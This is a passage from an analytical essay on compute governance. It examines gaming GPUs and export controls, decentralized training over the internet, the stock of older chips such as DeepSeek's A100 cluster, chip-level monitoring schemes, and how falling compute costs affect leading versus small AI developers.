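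Large runs also depend on reliable hardware, because one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta could replace a faulty chip with an identical spare and restart from a recent copy of the weights. Someone borrowing gaming computers from hundreds of strangers cannot do that so easily. Even data-centre links limit the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the largest run that present technology could complete efficiently in three months at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because beyond that the chips spend more and more of their time moving data.

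Another obstacle is that Nvidia's licence terms forbid the use of its gaming cards in data centres. Shavit lists such terms among the reasons organisations avoid the cards. The restriction matters to a company that wants to keep a good relationship with Nvidia, but it is unlikely to stop a group that is already hiding from a regulator.

### If consumer chips were good enough

In an appendix to his paper, Shavit conceded that developers might manage large-scale training on consumer chips with slow links, citing two early research projects, although it would be substantially slower and more expensive. If such methods became feasible for bad actors, he wrote, regulators might need a different way to detect training. They could search for data centres instead of tracking chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for undeclared nuclear facilities. They could also regulate the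 high-capacity switches needed to network thousands of gaming cards. Once they had found the cards, they might be able to retrofit them for monitoring, for example by permanently attaching each one to a processor that keeps records.

These measures would work best against a warehouse full of gaming cards. Matching the rated speed of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,000 RTX 4090s, which draw 2.7 megawatts before cooling, and a building that houses them is hard to hide. The measures would do much less about cards that stay in their owners' homes and communicate over the ordinary internet, because there is no data centre for inspectors to find and no need for special network switches.

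The US export rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, which left out the RTX 4090 gaming card. Nvidia then made data-centre chips with slower links for the Chinese market. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the rules, dropped the test of link speed. Under the new rule, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the strictest controls apply from a score of 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800. The RTX 4090, the most powerful gaming card of the time, scores about 5,300 in its fastest mode, so it fell just inside the controls.

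The rule was still more lenient towards gaming cards than towards data-centre chips. It exempted any chip that scored below 4,800 and that the maker had neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Exporters could use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for gaming cards above that score, but not for H100s. They had to notify the Bureau 25 days before shipping to China, and could then ship unless the Bureau required a licence. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores below 4,800.

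For data-centre chips, the Bureau also added a test of speed relative to chip area, so that buyers could not assemble the same computing power from many smaller chips. Gaming cards below 4,800 were also exempt from this test. The rule therefore limited the speed of each gaming card but not the number a buyer could collect, which is reasonable only as long as a thousand gaming cards are a poor substitute for a cluster of data-centre chips.

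### Training a model, adapting it and running it

Slow links between chips matter much less after training because, as Shavit noted, running a finished model takes far less communication. Many people now run open-weight models on consumer GPUs.

In a 2023 online post about the hardware needs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, one writer doubted that regulation and monitoring could keep anyone from ever building a dangerous system. He found this more plausible if AGI needed a giant cluster than if it could run on a single gaming PC. A commenter replied that the relevant hardware is what is needed to train AGI, rather than to run it. If regulators restricted training runs, the commenter argued, AGI would have to wait until someone could train it covertly with modest resources, which could take a long time.

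The author replied that the hardware needed to run the system would still matter if the weights leaked soon after training and whoever obtained them could change the system's goals from safe to unsafe, for instance by fine-tuning. Both conditions seem plausible enough that the commenter's point does not settle the question. If they hold, chip controls can delay the first dangerous system but do little to contain it afterwards, and how long containment lasts depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

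Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, and gaming cards can handle it well. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned two models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), tested with five worked examples in the prompt, rose from 13.5% to 34.5% correct. Qwen2.5 (14 billion), tested without examples, rose from 14% to about 80%. But Qwen had already scored 84% with examples before fine-tuning, because its developer had trained it on a lot of mathematics, so the fine-tuning mostly brought out an ability it already had. Shavit acknowledged that people could do serious damage by fine-tuning large models or by training small ones, such as vision systems for terrorists' drones, and that his scheme would not prevent it.

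### What a few gaming cards can train

Training from scratch on gaming cards has also become easier. LLMQ, which Schultheis and Alistarh released in December 2025, compensates for the cards' small memory by keeping much of the model's data in the computer's main memory and loading each part onto the card shortly before use. It also recomputes many intermediate results instead of storing them, and does most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. With these methods, a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one mid-range card with 16 GB of memory, and a 32-billion-parameter model fits on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. The four cards reach about half their theoretical speed, which is respectable even by data-centre standards.

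A model that fits on a card can still take years to train. The workstation processes 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with the 32-billion-parameter model. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 640 billion for this model, which would take six years. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the workstation would need 15 years to perform as many FLOP as went into GPT-3. Schultheis and Alistarh recommend the system for small, specialised models, and write that generalist models remain out of reach for anyone but large companies.

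Still, the four cards cost only about $8,000. Fifteen such workstations could in principle perform the FLOP of GPT-3's training run in a year. Their cards would cost $120,000, well below the $450,000 worth of H100 use calculated earlier for the same run. But LLMQ works only inside a single computer, so the workstations would need some other way to work on one model together.

### Training over the internet

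Linking computers over slow connections is an active field of research. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that are easily confused. Large technology companies may spread one training run over several of their own data centres, and volunteers, the only group of the two with much use for gaming cards, may train a model together over the internet.

The most important technique is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the participants average their changes. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the example, a 160-second exchange every 500 steps adds about 0.3 seconds per step, which is no more than the delay between two RTX 4090s in the same computer. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the added time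 to 0.08 seconds per step.

However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the group learns less from the same computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to reach the same performance. That penalty would be acceptable to someone with free hardware and no alternative, but a company that can build a data centre has little reason to accept it.

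DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, avoided this in a public run that Avraham and colleagues described in July 2026. The run divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive stages, and each computer held only one. The computers compressed the results they passed between stages about a hundredfold, while computers with the same stage averaged a small part of their weights in the background. The software sent more work to faster machines and skipped any that failed. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times.

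Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model was almost as good as one trained in the ordinary way. The company was testing its own product, but the result is impressive because the network handled slow links, small memories and unreliable participants at once. The run was small, however. At six operations per parameter per token, it used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 six years earlier.

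Other groups have trained larger models over the internet. By December 2025, the largest such runs, among them the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The upper figure is about twice GPT-3's total but about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of that year. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants who could join without anyone's permission. The developers report results competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size, though they caution that the models differ in training data and methods.

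Covenant-72B was trained with a relative of DiLoCo in which each participant keeps a full copy of the model. At 16 bits, 72 billion parameters take up 144 GB, six times the memory of an RTX 4090. The run therefore shows that ordinary internet connections are enough to link the participants, but not that gaming cards can train a model of that size. Pluralis's run is better evidence about consumer hardware, though it was much further from the frontier.

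The gap between training runs over the internet and frontier runs may narrow. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It considers this unlikely before 2030, mainly because of the amount of hardware required. Folding@home, a protein simulation project for medical research and the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation but not for a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, which would be enough for a frontier run, but its owners are paid to take part, and someone would have to offer owners of AI hardware a similar reward.

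A network that recruits strangers in public is also a poor way to train a model in secret, because regulators can read the invitation too. They could act against the organisers or join the run to see what it is training. A developer that owns all the machines and spreads them over many small sites would be harder to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that distributed training in general is a real challenge to rules based on compute, although developers who rely on it lose more efficiency as their runs get larger.

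## The objection from chips already sold

Even if governments extended their rules to gaming cards, the rules would miss the hardware that people already own, because most proposals for compute governance take effect when a company designs, makes or sells a chip.

Shavit's scheme illustrates the problem because it needs every chip to keep a record of its own work and to be listed in a directory of owners. Shavit proposed that the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, should occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Inspectors could later check these copies against the owner's account of its training runs. To stop the owner from tampering with the record, the chip needs an identity number burned into the hardware and a lock that prevents it from running altered firmware. Inspectors would use the directory, which would track each chip from the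 factory through every resale, to draw a random sample of chips to examine.

Shavit conceded that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to add them or even to find the chips. Chips that nobody can find are the more serious problem. Inspectors who know where an insecure chip is can visit the data centre and question its owner, but they will never sample a chip that is missing from the scheme's directory.

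### The smallest run that inspectors can detect

Shavit concluded that unmonitored hardware, including old chips and gaming cards, sets a lower bound on the size of training run that his scheme can reliably detect. A developer with N unmonitored chips, each doing useful work at s FLOP/s for T seconds, can complete a run of N × s × T FLOP without using any monitored chips. A government can still forbid smaller runs, but it needs another way to discover them, such as electricity records or a tip-off.

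N is the number of unmonitored chips that one developer can bring together, which is much smaller than the number in the world. A thousand companies with 300 old chips each can do only small training runs, but the same 300,000 chips in one cluster could do a very large one. Most owners also have no reason to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and governments could require these companies to report their old chips as well as their new ones. But the estimate covers chips of all ages, and old ones may be more scattered because data centres resell them.

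### How fast new chips replace old ones

In an online discussion about what compute governance could achieve before 2030, one participant argued that safety mechanisms built into chips would come late, because engineers would have to develop them, governments would have to require them, and the new chips would then need several years to make up most of the world's compute. Another participant replied that governments can monitor large training runs without on-chip mechanisms, but agreed that substantial hardware changes would take a long time.

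Data on Nvidia's chips give a fairly good idea of the last of these delays. Using the company's revenue and a dataset of AI data centres, Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips in use each quarter up to the end of 2024. The A100's generation entered the data in spring 2020 and made up more than half of the total five quarters later, in summer 2021. The H100's generation took equally long, rising from 3% in early 2023 to 59% in spring 2024. This is much less than several years, but a mechanism on half of the world's compute leaves the other half uncovered, and the five quarters would start only after the mechanism had been developed and the law passed.

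The unmonitored stock keeps growing in the meantime. Epoch's estimates for Nvidia's chips were:

| Generation | Early 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 11% | 2% |
| A100 (2020) | 86% | 21% |
| H100 (2022) | 3% | 77% |
| Total computing power | 9.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |

Shavit's paper appeared at the start of this period. A scheme that began at the end of the period would have had to cover four times as much existing hardware, except where the newer chips already had suitable security features. His count of the chips may also have been low. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so Epoch's figure for the A100's generation in early 2023 equals about 2.7 million A100s. Epoch extrapolated from a dataset that covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but its total changed by only about a quarter when it varied its main assumptions, which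 is too little to explain the difference from Shavit's count.

Shavit answered his own objection by saying that old chips might gradually become less important as new ones improved. The A100 generation's share of the world's compute did fall quickly, from 86% to 21% in less than two years, but its total computing power hardly changed, going from 8.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI, A100 sales declined in 2023 as Nvidia moved to the H100, but the A100s already in data centres mostly kept working. Anyone who owned enough of them for a particular training run in 2023 could still do that run at the end of 2024.

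More recent estimates also include chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, and Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million in May. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. The computing power that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year.

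At the end of 2024, the A100's generation had the computing power of about 830,000 H100s. It therefore makes up at most about 4% of today's stock, and less if many of the chips have since failed. This figure is rough because it combines two estimates that use different methods. The H100 will soon be an old chip too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below a tenth by January 2026. As the table shows, the H100's generation will leave behind a much larger stock than the A100's did.

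### What old chips can still train

The A100 is a good test of Shavit's reply. Suppose a training run uses 40% of the chip's peak speed and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One A100 then supplies 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ FLOP, or about 1.1 × 10²¹. The table uses this figure to calculate how many A100s would be needed for runs the size of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4. The compute figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates. The fourth column compares the number of chips with Epoch's estimate for the A100's generation at the end of 2024, which is equivalent to 2.6 million A100s.

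| Size of run | Training compute | A100s needed for 100 days | Share of the A100's generation | Time on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 290 | 0.01% | 3 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 18,500 | 0.7% | 6 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 460,000 | 18% | 13 years |

The reply holds for today's frontier training runs but fails for runs the size of GPT-3. A developer would have to bring together almost a fifth of the existing A100s for a run the size of Grok 4. A GPT-4-sized run would use less than 1% of them, though few organisations own a cluster that large. A GPT-3-sized run needs only 37 servers of eight chips each, and rules on new chips will not stop anyone who already has those servers.

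The argument so far assumes a fixed number of FLOP, but better algorithms allow the owner of an old chip to train better models on it. Even at 1.6 times a year, the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, a capability that took 18,500 A100s in 2023 would take about 4,500 in 2026. Old chips thus become more useful for reaching any fixed capability, even as they fall further behind the frontier. They also make low compute thresholds easier to evade than high ones. A developer would need about 93,000 unmonitored A100s to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within 100 days, but fewer than a thousand to exceed a limit of 10²⁴.

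The calculation assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak speed, which timings from a real A100 cluster can check. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster that DeepSeek uses. When a 13-billion-parameter language model was trained on 512 A100s, each step processed about 8.4 million tokens in 9.7 seconds. At six operations per parameter per token, each chip did about 131 trillion FLOP/s of useful work, or 42% of its peak. With 64 chips, the figure was 51%. For a different model, doubling the number of chips from 320 to 640 made training only 1.6 times as fast. An assumption of 40% is therefore reasonable for 290 chips but probably optimistic for 18,500, and for 460,000 it is little more than a guess.

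Memory is another constraint. DeepSeek's A100s have 40 GB each, so GPT-3's weights alone would fill nine of them at 16 bits per number. A cluster of 290 has plenty of room for that, but larger models require sending more data between chips. Hardware failures also slow training, but DeepSeek's system saves its progress every five minutes, so a failure loses at most five minutes of work.

Large runs are easier to find because they use more electricity. The servers of An and colleagues draw 2.5 kilowatts for every eight chips. At that rate, the GPT-3-sized run needs about 90 kilowatts before cooling, the GPT-4-sized run 5.8 megawatts and the Grok 4-sized run 144 megawatts. An inspector could easily overlook the first, but the last would be very hard to hide.

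Wear will eventually shrink the stock of old chips, but nobody knows how fast. Epoch assumes that a data-centre chip lasts five years on average, based on sources whose estimates range from three years to more than nine. If that average is right, about half of the A100s from 2021 have already failed, whereas most would still work if the average were nine years.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek is the best-known developer that already had a large stock of chips when the American export controls began in October 2022. It belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses neural networks for trading. An and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, write that their cluster has 10,000 A100s and was built in 2021. A wire story in ThePrint put the cost at 1 billion yuan, citing the company's website and social media posts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank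 in Washington, cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies had that many at the time, all large technology firms.

NSDPI (2025), an institute at the University of Virginia, dates the purchase to 2020, while the consultancy SemiAnalysis dates it to 2021. ThePrint's story also describes the 1,100 chips in an earlier High-Flyer cluster as A100s, but a Chinese magazine article, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), does not specify their type. Much of this information comes from the company itself, but the engineers published detailed measurements from the cluster, and there is little reason to doubt that High-Flyer had about 10,000 A100s before the controls.

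The engineers had chosen a cheaper version of the A100 and a much simpler network than Nvidia recommended, because most of the models they had planned for were small. Eight chips shared one network card, while Nvidia's standard server had nine cards for eight chips. This halved the cost of the cluster. When large language models arrived, the engineers added fast links between pairs of chips and wrote their own communication software. Someone who owns old chips but lacks such engineers would probably get less out of the chips.

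DeepSeek trained its best-known model of 2024, DeepSeek-V3, on newer chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. The main stage, training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, used 2.664 million of those hours and took less than two months on 2,048 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

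V3 therefore doesn't show what a developer can do with chips from before the first controls, but it does show how a stock of old chips builds up again each time a government tightens its rules. The October 2023 rule stopped further sales of the H800 but did not remove those already in China, and DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months later. NSDPI says the number of H800s High-Flyer bought is unknown.

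The A100s could probably have trained V3. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3's and a sixth as much as GPT-4's. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a similar figure, 2.9 × 10²⁴, using its own formulas. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 A100s could do 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. They would have needed longer in practice, because V3's weights alone would fill 34 of the 40 GB chips at 16 bits, the model's design causes heavy traffic between servers, and DeepSeek saved time with an 8-bit number format that the A100 doesn't support. Even at a third of the assumed speed, the run would have taken about three months. V3 was comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, so chips from 2021 could probably have produced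 a model close to the frontier of late 2024, given V3's algorithms.

Finding those algorithms also took compute. The V3 report states that its count of GPU-hours excludes earlier research and test runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final run cost $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers and owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in addition to the 10,000 A100s. CSIS notes that this estimate relies on anonymous sources. If the estimate is roughly right, the final run used about 4% of the newer chips for two months.

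Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a large model. If so, the whole V3 programme would have kept the A100 cluster busy for at least five months instead of one. A developer who wants to stay at the frontier must repeat this work for every new model.

Old chips are quite well suited to some of this research. An and colleagues tested the A100 cluster on a 16-billion-parameter model that used an early version of V3's design. Producing training data and evaluating models also require less communication between chips than the main run, because copies of a model can work independently. A company can give such tasks to its old chips and keep the new ones for the main run.

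DeepSeek still needed more computing power than its A100s could provide. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was the export controls on advanced chips and had never been funding. In a transcript that leaked in July 2026, Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 AI chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham thinks these could plausibly run DeepSeek's models for its customers and do much of the later training, but found no proof that the company had used Huawei chips for the main training of its latest model.

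## The first reply: the leaders move ahead as costs fall

DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with companies that had many more. People who object to compute governance because of falling prices, gaming cards or old chips describe how cheap hardware helps developers who are behind, but say little about the leaders, who benefit from the same falling prices. If a dollar buys twice as much computing as before, a company with $100 million and a start-up with $100,000 can both buy twice as much.

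In November 2023 Pilz and colleagues, including Heim, replied that falling costs spread existing capabilities to more developers but also let the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025.

### An argument first made about data

Most of the idea appeared earlier, in work on data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. They concluded that the obvious guess, that firms with huge datasets would lose their advantage, was only partly right.

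They described performance as a function f(d) of the quantity of data d, and assumed that more data always helps but eventually helps less and less. Better data efficiency could act like giving everyone the same amount of extra data, so that performance becomes f(d + c), or like multiplying everyone's data, so that it becomes f(a × d) with a greater than 1. In both cases a developer needs less data to reach a given performance, which they called the access effect, and gets more performance from the data it already has, which they called the performance effect.

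The two forms affect competition differently. Giving each firm a million more examples greatly helps one that has a thousand and barely helps one that has a billion, whereas doubling the value of everyone's data leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Cheaper chips multiply the compute that every budget buys, so a budget 100 times as large still buys 100 times as much compute after prices fall.

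### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues replaced data with money. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, turns the money into a compute budget, and algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, turns the compute into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working software. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, while a capability may appear rather suddenly once performance is high enough.

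Both functions improve over time, so every budget will yield more performance next year than it does this year. This is the performance effect, and the access effect follows from it. Suppose $10 million is just enough to reach some level of performance today. Next year, $10 million will take a developer past that level. A very small budget will still fall short of it, and performance rises continuously with spending, so some budget between the two will reach that level exactly. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect is the vertical shift of the curve and the access effect is the horizontal shift. As long as extra compute still improves performance, cheaper compute produces both effects.

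Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and a "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. The first actor is a large compute investor trying to advance the frontier. The second, such as a small AI company, spends substantial sums but does not try to lead. The third is an individual or academic group with very little money. At the start, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can train such a model, then the smaller company, and finally the individual or academic group. By then the other two have reached much higher performance.

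Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run, the smaller company $1 million and the individual $10,000. Suppose also that the cost of a given capability halves 1.82 times a year, the combined rate for hardware and image-recognition algorithms calculated earlier. The smaller company would reach Capability X about 3.6 years after the leader, and the individual about 7.3 years after. With no progress in algorithms, the delays would be about 14 and 27 years. At a given rate, the delay depends only on the ratio between the budgets, so the leader would not get a longer head start if Capability X were more expensive.

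*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary for a wider audience, describes a leader that has already found a more dangerous Capability Y when the smaller company reaches X. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to watch the biggest developers most closely. Pilz and colleagues note an exception for specialised models. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3, and similar tools could help design biological weapons. A government that watched only the largest training runs would miss such a model.

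### If the assumptions are wrong

The example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to better chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop each of these assumptions later in the paper.

Spending has not stayed constant. They report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, up from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Most of the increase came from the large investors, so the gap in performance grew wider than in the example. They add that spending can grow exponentially only for a limited time.

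Access to improvements is also unequal, which mostly favours the leaders. Large companies can hire the best researchers, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. When a method is secret, other developers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows it, or discover it themselves. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers.

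There is now some evidence on how unequal access is. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, came from training compute, from progress shared across the field, and from methods particular to its developer. All ten major developers studied got more from a given amount of compute than small developers did, by factors ranging from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft. These factors are rough, because models from a single company also differed greatly in efficiency, and distillation can make a developer look more efficient than it is.

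Even a published algorithm may help small developers less than large ones, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most savings appear only at large scale. But Ho and colleagues tested whether better algorithms made performance rise faster with scale, and found a negligible effect in their data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves a model only if the developer has enough compute to exploit it. New algorithms would then help the leaders but not the smallest developers, so they would have no access effect. The truth probably lies between this extreme and Ho and colleagues' result, since small models have clearly improved.

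The leaders' position weakens if we drop the remaining assumption, that a small developer must train its own model. It can instead pay for access to someone else's over the internet, in which case the owner can still refuse dangerous requests, or download an open-weight model such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. It could also steal the weights. A downloaded model is like the gift of extra data that Tucker and colleagues describe. It is worth the same number of FLOP to everyone, which is a large gain for an individual but no gain for a company that already has a better model. The delays of 3.6 and 7.3 years then shrink to however long the leader, or another developer with a similar model, waits before releasing the weights.

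The model also assumes that developers have enough training data. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that developers could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. If data rather than compute became scarce, whoever owned unusual data would have an advantage that cheaper chips could not remove.

### A 64-fold gap in four years

In 2023 researchers believed that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months and hardware price-performance about every two years. The table projects these rates from a year when a developer with a fixed budget can just afford a frontier run. The last column also includes algorithmic progress, using Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months.

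| Years | Compute in a frontier run | Compute a fixed budget buys | Gap | Cost of a fixed number of FLOP | Cost of a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 71% | 28% |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 64 | 2.8 | 23 | 35% | 2% |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 64 | 25% | 0.6% |

After four years, the fixed budget buys four times as much compute, but the frontier has grown 256-fold, so the developer now has 1/64 of the compute of a frontier run. If the original run cost $1 million, a run at the new frontier costs $64 million. The chip price objection is therefore wrong about the frontier. If everyone has better algorithms, the gap still does not change, because the algorithms multiply what both developers get from their compute by the same factor.

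But after the same four years, repeating the original run with the same number of FLOP costs only $250,000, and matching its performance with newer algorithms costs about $6,200. The objection is correct about a fixed capability, as Pilz and colleagues say. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread even if the leaders keep their models to themselves, and Heim and Pilz expect only a short window before many poorer groups can reproduce a new one. If the worry is that criminals will have a model good enough to break into a hospital's computers, OpenAI having a better model does little to address it.

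The 64-fold gap in compute amounts to a delay of only 1.8 years. At these rates, a frontier run gains 3.33 doublings a year from compute and algorithms together, while the developer with the fixed budget gains 1.83. After four years, that developer reaches the level the frontier reached after 2.2 years. The delay grows by a little over five months each year.

The figure of 64 may also be too high. It requires the leaders to increase their spending 64-fold in four years, doubling it every eight months. Elsewhere in their paper, Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors double their spending every two years. At that rate, spending would grow only fourfold and frontier compute 16-fold, so the gap would still widen, but to 4 instead of 64. The rise in cost from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $100 million for GPT-4 does fit a doubling time of about eight months, but those are only two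 figures from a single company, and one is an unofficial upper bound. Part of the growth in frontier compute also came from shorter number formats, which gave every developer who switched more operations per dollar.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

The model shows that the developer with the largest budget stays in first place, provided everyone has the same algorithms. It does not show how much first place is worth, which depends on how steeply performance rises with compute. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the idea and made no claim about the slopes.

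On some tasks, extra compute eventually brings little improvement. Software has identified handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader with a thousand times more compute could gain almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. They also describe practical ceilings, where a model could still improve but nobody would notice. For instance, a voice-controlled device that recognises twenty commands gains nothing from understanding rare words better. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues as before, and small developers catch up. The leaders may still dominate the market because customers are used to their products, but this commercial advantage does not stop a dangerous capability from spreading.

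Pilz and colleagues thought that most AI applications were still far from any technical ceiling, but the leaders' advantage can shrink even without one. Language models have steeply diminishing returns to training compute. Researchers measure these returns with the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some of the loss is irreducible because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute C.

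If reducible loss scales with compute as C^−0.05, for example, a leader with 64 times as much compute multiplies its reducible loss by 64^−0.05, or 0.81, a reduction of only about 19%. The result depends heavily on the exponent. The −0.057 from OpenAI's early research on scaling gives a 21% reduction, while the −0.155 that later work derived from DeepMind's Chinchilla model gives 48%.

### Meek models

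Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), develop this criticism most fully in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that "meek" models, those trained by developers with small, fixed budgets, will eventually perform about as well as the best models, even if the leaders keep increasing their spending exponentially.

They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. With the Chinchilla exponent, the loss is 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, and $1,000 initially buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. These assumptions give the following results:

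| Years | Leader's compute divided by the meek model's | Difference in loss | Meek model's reducible loss divided by the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 52 |

The difference in loss peaks after 3.3 years, when the leader has about 67 times as much compute, and then shrinks even though the lead in compute keeps growing. This happens because both models' losses approach the same floor of 1.7. The leader's loss nears the floor first and then barely falls, while the other model's loss keeps falling. With the older exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years. The result changes little if the leaders stop raising their budgets after five years, because by then extra compute has little effect on their loss.

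The last row is unrealistic because the leader would spend over $100 trillion on one training run, roughly the world's annual economic output. But convergence is well under way by the tenth year, when the leader spends about $340 million.

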